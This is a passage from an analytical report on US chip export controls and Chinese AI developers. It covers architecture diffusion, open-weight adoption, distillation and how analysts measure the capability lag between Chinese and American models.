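*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a Chinese survey, describes V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as sharing the same basic mixture-of-experts design. In its technical report on K2, Moonshot says the model's architecture resembles V3's. Moonshot added experts and halved the number of attention heads, the parallel units that draw on earlier text. It calculated that keeping V3's 128 heads would have increased the computation for a long text by 83 per cent.

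Mistral's model is even closer to V3 in size. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes Large 3 as a "DeepSeekV3-style" mixture of experts with fewer, larger experts and a different routing formula. According to ApX, a website that lists model specifications, it also has V3's 61 layers and compresses its attention memory to the same size. Mistral could freely buy Nvidia's best chips and trained Large 3 on unrestricted ones, so the design DeepSeek had fitted to the H800 was evidently useful even without that chip's limits.

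Multi-head latent attention (MLA), V3's method for compressing attention memory, has spread less evenly. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) catalogued 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*. A small Chinese model, MiniCPM3-4B, was using MLA by September 2024, four months after DeepSeek published it. Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-5 and the LongCat models of the Chinese delivery company Meituan adopted it later. But Alibaba's Qwen models use other designs, as do the American models Llama 4, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3. The instructions in Mistral AI's *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603* select software made for MLA, but Mistral Medium 3.5, released a month later, uses an older kind of attention. Tan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, conclude that attention designs are becoming more diverse.

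Methods also flow from America to China. Raschka (2026) points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 uses essentially the same expert layers as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. These layers compress the data before it reaches the experts, an idea similar to MLA. Three quarters of the attention layers in Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model use Gated DeltaNet, which researchers at MIT and Nvidia introduced in 2024.

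### GRPO

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, in its February 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath* and later used it to train R1. The usual method at the time, which OpenAI had published in 2017, trains a second model to predict how well the first will score. That second model is often as large as the first, so it takes up a lot of memory and compute. GRPO does without it by having the model attempt each question several times and comparing each score with the group's average:

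advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, and four of 16 attempts are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

GRPO spread quickly after R1 came out in January 2025. Alibaba used it for Qwen3 in May 2025, and Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June. Among other changes, Mistral discarded every group in which all attempts received the same score, because such groups provide no training signal.

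Nvidia, an American company with as many chips as it wanted, used both a method and training data from DeepSeek to build Llama-Nemotron Ultra, an open reasoning model it released in spring 2025. Nvidia started from one of Meta's Llama models, trained it on reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek's R1, and then applied DeepSeek's GRPO method to improve it beyond R1.

The idea behind GRPO, comparing several attempts at the same problem, does not depend on China's shortage of chips. Researchers in Amsterdam proposed it in 2019, and DeepSeek later showed that it works for training large reasoning models.

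### Sparse attention

In September 2025, DeepSeek published an experimental model with its learned form of sparse attention, which attends only to the most relevant earlier tokens. Zhipu released GLM-5, which uses the same method, in February 2026. Zhipu's technical report on GLM-5 shows how much work a developer still has to do to adopt another developer's method after reading about it.

Zhipu first compared several alternatives on an older model with nine billion parameters, training four versions on 190 billion tokens each. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or roughly $60,000 of H800 time at $2 an hour. The alternative that needed the least computation, in which every other layer uses only nearby text, lost 30 points on a test of long documents. The best alternative lost five to nine points on the hardest tests.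 DeepSeek's method, which Zhipu tested separately on another model, lost less than half a point at the same length.

Zhipu then converted GLM-5 itself with about 20 billion tokens of additional training, compared with the 944 billion DeepSeek had used for V3.2. The converted model scored close to the ordinary version on long documents. Zhipu estimates that the method cuts attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

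MLA caused more trouble, lowering the score on a programming test from 38.5 to 33.5 with the training method Zhipu was using. Zhipu had to change the method to raise the score to 36.7. It also found that DeepSeek had chosen V3's number of attention heads to suit the H800, which made that number a poor choice for other chips. Zhipu cut the number by a third and made each head larger, which mattered because it was adapting GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips.

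Later Zhipu models kept DeepSeek's sparse attention and added to it. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 has reused token choices across layers since June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, released that September, does much the same. DeepSeek may have taken the idea from Zhipu or found it independently. No American model in the inventory by Tan and colleagues uses DeepSeek's sparse attention.

### What closed laboratories have adopted

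Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can say which of these methods their models use. If one of them had adopted MLA after DeepSeek published it, outsiders might see only a lower price or a longer input limit, and either could have many other causes. The three companies may also have already had equivalent methods and learned little from V3.

This secrecy favours the leaders. A closed laboratory can read everything DeepSeek publishes without publishing its own methods. According to Pilz and colleagues, closed laboratories' efficiency methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs, and otherwise through leaks and independent rediscovery. If a leader has ten times the follower's chips and private methods that double its efficiency, it has 20 times the follower's effective compute. At the growth rates used earlier, the private methods lengthen the follower's lag from about 14 months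 to about 18.

### When everyone adopts a method that halves the cost of training

Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the follower publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a model to any given level. Each developer can then do with its existing chips what used to take twice as many. The leader's effective compute goes from ten units to 20 and the follower's from one to two, so the ratio is still

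(2 × 10) / (2 × 1) = 10.

Both developers can now train better models. At the earlier growth rates, doubling effective compute equals ln 2 / (ln 3 + ln 2.5) = 0.34 years of growth, so each developer reaches every later level about four months sooner. The lag between them stays the same.

The table shows the earlier case in which export controls halve the follower's compute, under the assumption that the shortage leads the follower to invent the method.

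| Situation | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 10 | 2 | 5 | 9.6 months |
| Controls, no new method | 10 | 1 | 10 | 13.7 months |
| Controls, follower keeps the method secret | 10 | 2 | 5 | 9.6 months |
| Controls, everyone adopts the method | 20 | 2 | 10 | 13.7 months |

A Chinese developer that kept an efficient method secret would cancel the effect of the controls on its lag, but publishing the method lets the leader use it to restore its advantage. This weakens the argument that the controls backfire, because DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot publish most of what they find. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, similarly told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier".

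The argument is much stronger as a claim about what the public can download. When everyone adopts the method, the follower has as much effective compute as it would have had without controls, so its open models reach each capability on the same date as they would have without them. The controls then increase the leader's advantage without delaying open models. Defenders still benefit, because the leader reaches each capability four months sooner, which gives them four more months to prepare before an open model matches it. But controls intended to delay the public's access to a dangerous capability would not achieve that aim.

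All this assumes that the shortage led to an invention worth a full doubling, and that nobody would have made it otherwise. If American researchers would have published the same method in the same month, the controls would only have delayed the follower and its open models by four months.

A method can also help one side more than the other. Suppose it halves training costs on the follower's older chips but cuts the leader's by only a quarter, because newer chips already have fast links. The ratio would fall from 10 to 6.7 and the lag from 13.7 months to 11.3. DeepSeek's communication schedule is an example, since Nvidia's newest systems hardly need it. Another method might double the follower's efficiency but triple the leader's, because it works better in large models. The ratio would then rise to 15 and the lag to about 16 months.

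Developers in the middle also gain. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk", a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). At the speed Nvidia achieved when training V3 on such hardware, those chips could have performed about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, more than six times as many as V3's pre-training took. Mistral reports in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* that the model scored 19.7 per cent on a private programming test, against 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 17.8 for GLM-5.3. Chinese developers who publish their methods therefore also help competitors with better access to chips.

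### Who can use the released weights

Chip controls on China do little to limit what people elsewhere do with a Chinese model, because the licence requirements are aimed at chips meant for Chinese companies. A hospital in France or a start-up in California that downloads Kimi K3 can run it on chips it already owns or rents. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS decided not to enforce, would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights.

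Users still need enough memory to run a model. Kimi K3 needs at least 35 H100s just to hold its weights at one byte per parameter, while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B fits on one. Far more organisations can afford 35 H100s than can afford to train a model like Kimi K3, and those that can't afford the chips can pay a cloud company that hosts the model. Zhipu's report on GLM-5 lists services run by Amazon and Google among the model's hosts. The controls can therefore make a Chinese model harder to serve in China than in the United States.

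Chinese open models are widely used, though the figures are rough and somewhat old. In the year to August 2025, new Chinese models accounted for about 17 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and new American ones for just under 16 per cent, according to researchers at MIT and Hugging Face. Several months later, Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Cipher Brief that 17 of the top 20 models on the site were Chinese, but the article does not include the ranking method. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems may download the same small model thousands of times, while a cloud company may download a large one once and serve it to millions of people.

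Companies and public bodies outside China also build products on these models:

- **Cursor,** an American company that makes programming software, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in March 2026. It said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model had gone into the Chinese base.
- **Airbnb** relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer-service agent, its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025. He described Qwen as good, fast and cheap.
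- **AI Singapore,** a national research programme, chose a Qwen model in November 2025 as the base for a new version of Sea-Lion, its model for South-East Asian languages.

Cursor did not have to pay to train the base model, and it could improve on Moonshot's work using chips that Moonshot cannot legally import under the controls.

Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese programmers adopted the major open models at similar rates just after release, but that American adoption levelled off sooner. Researchers in the two countries mention Chinese models in their papers about equally often, but American patents hardly mention them. American companies may be avoiding Chinese models in commercial products, or using them without saying so. Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after a user spotted it.

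Users also improve the weights after release. Jin and colleagues found that, at every model size they examined, the best versions retrained by other people matched or beat the developer's own release on standard tests, with the largest gains for small models. A model's capabilities at release therefore don't limit what the public can eventually do with it.

Attackers can use open models too. On a test of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, reported in Mistral's announcement of Large 4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57 per cent and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, scored 56 per cent. Mistral's own model scored 51 per cent. Mistral also reports that an earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, refused only 51 per cent of harmful hacking requests, compared with 94 per cent for Kimi K3. Even a high refusal rate offers limited protection in an open model, because users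 can train the model to stop refusing.

### Did the controls make Chinese developers more open?

If the controls caused Chinese companies to publish their weights, the controls are partly responsible for the spread of these models. This could plausibly have happened in two ways. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model and let others serve it. Restrictions on foreign technology also make software more valuable if nobody abroad can withdraw it. Jin and colleagues compare open models to OpenHarmony, an open operating system that Huawei developed while it was losing access to parts of Google's Android.

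Chinese support for openness began before the chip controls. The government encouraged open innovation in its Internet Plus strategy of 2015 and made open source part of its national digital strategy in the five-year plan that began in 2021. In August 2022, two months before the first controls, Zhipu and Tsinghua University released the weights of GLM-130B, then one of the largest language models available to outside researchers. Government support has grown since, and a 2025 policy called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". The government cites technological self-reliance as one of its reasons, and the controls have probably made that goal more urgent.

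DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave different reasons in his July 2024 interview with 36Kr. He said that a closed model gives its developer only a temporary advantage, that DeepSeek's lasting value lay in what its team had learned, and that publishing attracts talented people and earns respect. He complained about the chip embargo in the same interview but did not connect it with openness. As a founder, he had reason to present his choices flatteringly.

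Commercial motives can also explain much of why Chinese developers release open weights. A model from a company behind the frontier is usually weaker than the best closed models, so charging for access might earn little, but releasing it for free can quickly make an unknown company famous. Foreign customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers. Alibaba, which released more than 100 open models in its Qwen2.5 family in 2024, also sells the cloud computing to run them. Meta and Mistral, which did not face chip controls, have also published their models.

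Other Chinese companies have kept their best models closed under the same controls. ByteDance offers its leading Doubao models only as a service, although it has published some smaller ones. Its apps already reach hundreds of millions of people, and by ChinaTalk's estimate it has the largest offshore cluster, so it has less need for other companies to distribute or serve its models. ByteDance's case is equally consistent with the idea that a chip shortage encourages openness and with the commercial explanation.

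Baidu defended closed models until early 2025, then published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 family in June. The most obvious reason is competition from DeepSeek, whose R1 model had drawn users and attention away from Chinese companies that charged for access. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 but had published the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model by August 2026. BIS loosened its rules on H200 exports between those dates, so Alibaba became more open while the controls, if anything, became less strict.

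The controls may have strengthened Chinese companies' existing preference for open weights, but they are unlikely to be its main cause. If the companies would have published their models anyway, controls that slow them also delay the models everyone else can download. But if the controls did cause the companies to publish, people worldwide can now download models that would otherwise have stayed on Chinese servers.

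## What the measured gap says about the effect of the controls

On 3 December 2026, after four years of export controls, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best American models on a widely used index. A lag this short does not by itself show that the controls have worked poorly. Its length depends heavily on how analysts measure it, and even a perfect measurement would not show how long it would have been without the controls.

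### How analysts measure a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the source of the 93-day figure. It uses an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, only because another 29 days had passed.

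A company's lag grows by a day every day until its next release. If the company launches a model every six months and is two months behind at each launch, its lag ranges from two to eight months and averages five. People tend to quote the lag on launch day, when it is lowest.

Gaps measured in points also swing. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, Artificial Analysis expected its release to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to three, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that six weeks later K3.1 Pro trailed by 11 to 12 points.

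The measured gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so the company was only 52 days behind at launch. The announcement date is better for judging what a Chinese developer can build, while the date the weights were published is better for judging what the public can download. The lag for open-weight models also differs slightly from the lag for Chinese models, because some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and one of the best open models in mid-2024 was Meta's.

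### What distorts the figures

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, was about as capable as American models that were two months old, according to DeepSeek's own figures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that are not public.

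| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 46 | 63 | 79 |

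V4 nearly matches the other models on the tests where all the models score above 90, but it falls far behind on the hacking challenges and the two private tests. An analyst who used only the first two rows would find almost no lag.

CAISI combines the tests with a method from school examinations, in which each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub>, each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, and the chance of success is

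1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Other analysts get very different figures for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used Artificial Analysis' general index and put V4 only 2.2 months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 tests and found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones.

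Training towards public tests could explain part of that difference. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build many practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combination of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work. American developers can also train towards public tests, so the practice distorts the measured lag only if Chinese developers do it more. Private tests may also be harder or cover different skills, which would widen the gap even if nobody trained towards the public ones.

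Developers also publish results selectively. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard programming tests, but on PortBench it scored 42 per cent, well below the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot's announcement of K3 was more balanced. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 tests in it, and K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on only 12.

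Stronger models that laboratories have not released make the measured lag too short. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Followers need some time between training and release as well, so only the difference counts:

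lag in training = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader releases a model 114 days after finishing training and the follower takes 30, a three-month lag between releases means a lag of almost six months in training. Chip controls act on training, so they should be judged by the longer lag.

### Current figures

General indices currently give shorter lags than most specialised tests. CAISI's latest overall assessment of a Chinese model is its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that open and closed models can handle.

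| Model | What the tests cover | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open models | Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| Best open models | Length of task, September 2026 | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability, July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 months |
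| GLM-5.2 | Hacking, July 2026 | CAISI | About 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |

Mozilla's figure uses data from METR, an evaluation group that times human experts on tasks and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Both can do a job that takes a person less than eight hours. For jobs that take between eight and 12 hours, a customer has to use a closed model or wait about four months for an open one.

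CAISI has not published an overall lag for Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. In July, it tested K3's hacking ability with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and found a large gap between K3 and the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models built an attack that could run any code on the target in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 still finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it is capable enough to endanger a poorly defended company.

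We would expect this result if the controls narrowed the range of abilities that followers can match, but it is weak evidence that they did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the reason, which makes sense if American companies block most hacking questions and so leave little to copy. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks, so a gap in tests of that model could reflect that choice. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of the pattern for K3.

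### How the lag has moved since 2023

The lag is shorter than it was in 2023, but there is much less agreement about whether it has kept shrinking since early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and measure, for each period, how long open models took to match an early leader.

| Period | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
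| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | A May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

The time roughly halves with each period, but three points are not many for a trend, and the last one depends on which model counts as the leader. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

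Developers behind the frontier are also catching up in hacking tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), AISI used 70 tests of narrow skills for part of this work, and the lag was somewhat longer on multi-step attacks.

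General measures of the gap look flatter. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's figures for the day of release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. They show no steady decline.

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a line through two years of scores on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the prediction seriously. The same calculation on 18 separate tests showed an almost constant lag of just under five months, and much of the improvement on the main index came from programming. On 3 December, Raschka found the 93-day lag, though on a different index.

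The lag therefore did not grow noticeably in the years after BIS banned the H800 and then restricted the H20, so the controls did not quickly leave Chinese developers a generation behind. They could still have had a smaller effect that other changes in the same period masked. Chinese developers gained access to more chips abroad, distillation became more useful, and reinforcement learning produced a new kind of model that was still cheap for followers to copy.

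### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be without the controls. The controls could have lengthened the lag from one month to Raschka's three, or they might have made no difference.

The lag formula gives some idea of what to expect. At the earlier growth rates, with efficiency tripling every year, the estimated national ratios imply lags of between six and a half months and a year. Running the formula backwards shows how large a disadvantage each measured lag implies:

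| Measured lag | Implied compute disadvantage |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 months | 2.7 to 1 |
| 8 months | 3.8 to 1 |

The difference in chips alone would explain roughly the eight-month lag CAISI found for V4. Kimi K3.1 Pro's three-month lag is shorter than that difference would predict, so something must have made up for part of the shortage. It could be distillation, or followers' efficiency could be improving much faster than threefold a year. At Scher's median of sixteenfold a year, a five-to-one disadvantage produces a lag of only about five months.

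The controls can still matter even then. Halving a follower's compute adds about four months to the lag at the threefold rate and just over two at the sixteenfold rate. Either is a large share of a lag of three to eight months, so the controls could be working even though the lag is short. American developers also have more money, so a longer lag would not prove that the controls work.

### Three explanations and what they predict

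One explanation for the short lag is that the controls have been ineffective, because smuggling and legal purchases gave Chinese developers about as much compute as they would have bought without them. If so, smuggled chips should cost little more than legal ones, and closing one route should make little difference because buyers would switch to another. The high price of smuggled chips is evidence against the strongest version of this explanation.

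A second explanation is that the controls cut the supply of chips, but distillation and offshore compute made up for much of the loss. This is roughly Anthropic's view of distillation. If it is right, the lag will grow when those two routes close, and the companies that relied on them most will suffer most. Moonshot would be one of them. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

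Followers may instead have enough compute and be limited by their need for skilled engineers, good data and the knowledge that an approach works. In that case, well-supplied followers should lag about as much as Chinese ones, and losing some chips should delay them little. Interconnects wrote that Moonshot was competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". It attributed K3 to good work on known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training environments, and R1's earlier success to a quick switch to reasoning models.

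These explanations can each be true of different companies. A developer with 50,000 chips and a weak team may be short of ideas, while one with a strong team and 5,000 chips is short of compute.

DeepSeek's record does not clearly show whether the controls slowed the company. V4 came out 16 months after V3. Its reported delay and DeepSeek's reported failure to train an earlier model on Huawei chips are consistent with a shortage of good chips, but large models run late for many reasons, and nobody has shown that the controls delayed V4. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had expected V4 to narrow the gap with frontier models more than it did in early results.

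Supporters of the controls could cite V4 as the result they had predicted, since Amodei said in January 2025 that the gap in chips would grow. Critics could reply that Moonshot, under the same controls, announced a much stronger model less than three months after V4. According to Axios, American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models with similar tests in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. His department also runs the export controls, so it has an interest in the outcome. CAISI publishes its methods, which makes its results easier to trust than Lutnick's summary, although outsiders cannot rerun the private tests.

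### Developers that can buy any chip they like

Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. That lag was almost three times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro's at release. No export rule limits Amazon's chip purchases, so Ergo's longer lag suggests that plentiful chips are not enough to keep a developer close to the frontier.

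The comparison has several problems. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion, so Amazon may have wanted a cheaper model rather than the strongest one it could build. Nobody outside Amazon knows how much compute it used to build Ergo. Copying Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms would also be legally riskier for an American company than for a Chinese one. If Moonshot copied them, part of its advantage over Amazon would come from distillation, which supports the second explanation rather than the third.

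Other well-supplied developers have fallen behind Chinese ones too:

- **Meta** came within 71 days of the frontier with Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Its next model, Llama 4 Maverick, disappointed after DeepSeek-R1, according to Cloutier and colleagues. In October 2026 its new Muse Wonder ranked below K3.1 Pro, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported.
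- **Google** owns nearly twice as many chips as all of China is thought to use. Many people still thought it had dropped out of the leading group until it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, according to 佘.
- **Mistral** trained Large 4 on unrestricted Nvidia chips and roughly matched DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 on a private programming test. It has far less money than Meta or Google, so it is closer to Moonshot's position without the controls.

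Meta is the most informative case because its lag changed so much even though it had plenty of chips throughout. Management, staff and research choices evidently make a difference of many months. K3.1 Pro even ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index in October, which reflects the limits of a single index more than OpenAI's supply of chips.

These cases show that chips are not sufficient, but Moonshot might still benefit from having more. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best model from a large group of Chinese developers, while Ergo comes from an American company outside the leading group. The best American developer has a lag of zero by definition. Comparing the best Chinese developer with the fifth- or sixth-best American one makes the controls look weaker than they are. A fairer test would compare Chinese and American developers behind the frontier that have similar teams and budgets,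 or follow one company as its access to chips changed.

### November 2026

The events of November 2026 come closest to such a test, since Chinese companies are losing access to resources they had been using. The new rule on remote access threatens their offshore compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already made distillation harder over the preceding months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the American government and the Chinese companies' American rivals are clamping down at the same time.

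Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. According to The Business Times, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the person said the chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately comment.

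Cornelißen estimates that Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027 if Moonshot lost all its offshore compute and its release interval doubled to a year, as Moonshot expects. If Moonshot were still about two months behind at each launch, its average lag would rise from five months to eight. The best Chinese model's lag would rise less if other Chinese companies released strong models between Moonshot's launches.

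The safeguards have not completely stopped distillation. Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to a Reuters report covered in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Distilling those models helps Moonshot only as long as they are better than its own at something.

佘 sees K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese models do not depend on distillation, because Moonshot released it after the American companies had strengthened their defences. Moonshot itself credits K3's improvement to new architecture and training methods. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, which Moonshot built before most of the recent defences, and Moonshot could have trained it on data collected earlier. 佘 also admits that Chinese companies released no flagship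 model in the three months before K3.1 Pro, while the leading American companies released several.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) raises the possibility of Chinese models falling up to nine months behind. The lag formula suggests that this is possible, but only if Chinese developers lose both offshore compute and distillation. Losing all offshore compute would add just under three months to Raschka's figure of three months. If distillation had been halving the compute that a Chinese developer needed, losing it would add about four more, for a total of almost ten. Either loss alone would leave the lag at six or seven months. This calculation assumes that both routes are completely closed, which Moonshot's switch to other teacher models already makes doubtful.

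The controls could become less effective over time. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the restrictions to reduce access to chips in the short term but to give Beijing another reason to speed up its own chip development.

None of this has yet produced a measured change in the lag. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, and existing data centres have until February to obtain licences. The rule can hardly have caused Zhipu to miss a date in the same month, so the delay so far is mostly evidence about distillation, or about the ordinary difficulty of building a model with roughly three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. There are early signs that the rule is shifting chips away from Chinese customers. Asian data centres were seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to a headline in The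 Business Times. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 also fell 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October, though a price can fall for many other reasons in so short a time.

The sources also have their own interests. A Chinese company that is behind schedule would rather blame US export controls than its own engineers, and it may hope to persuade the Chinese government to admit more foreign chips. OpenAI and Anthropic want their safeguards to look effective. Nearly all the claims about delays come from unnamed sources cited by Reuters and The Information.

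Because the two measures tightened together, a longer lag in 2027 would not show which of them caused it, but differences between companies and tasks could help. If the cause is offshore compute, ByteDance and Moonshot should slow down more than developers that train mainly on chips inside China. If it is distillation, Chinese models should fall further behind on long software projects, where good examples are expensive to produce, than on mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. If neither pattern appears and the lag stays at three or four months after February, it will be much harder to argue that compute limits these companies.
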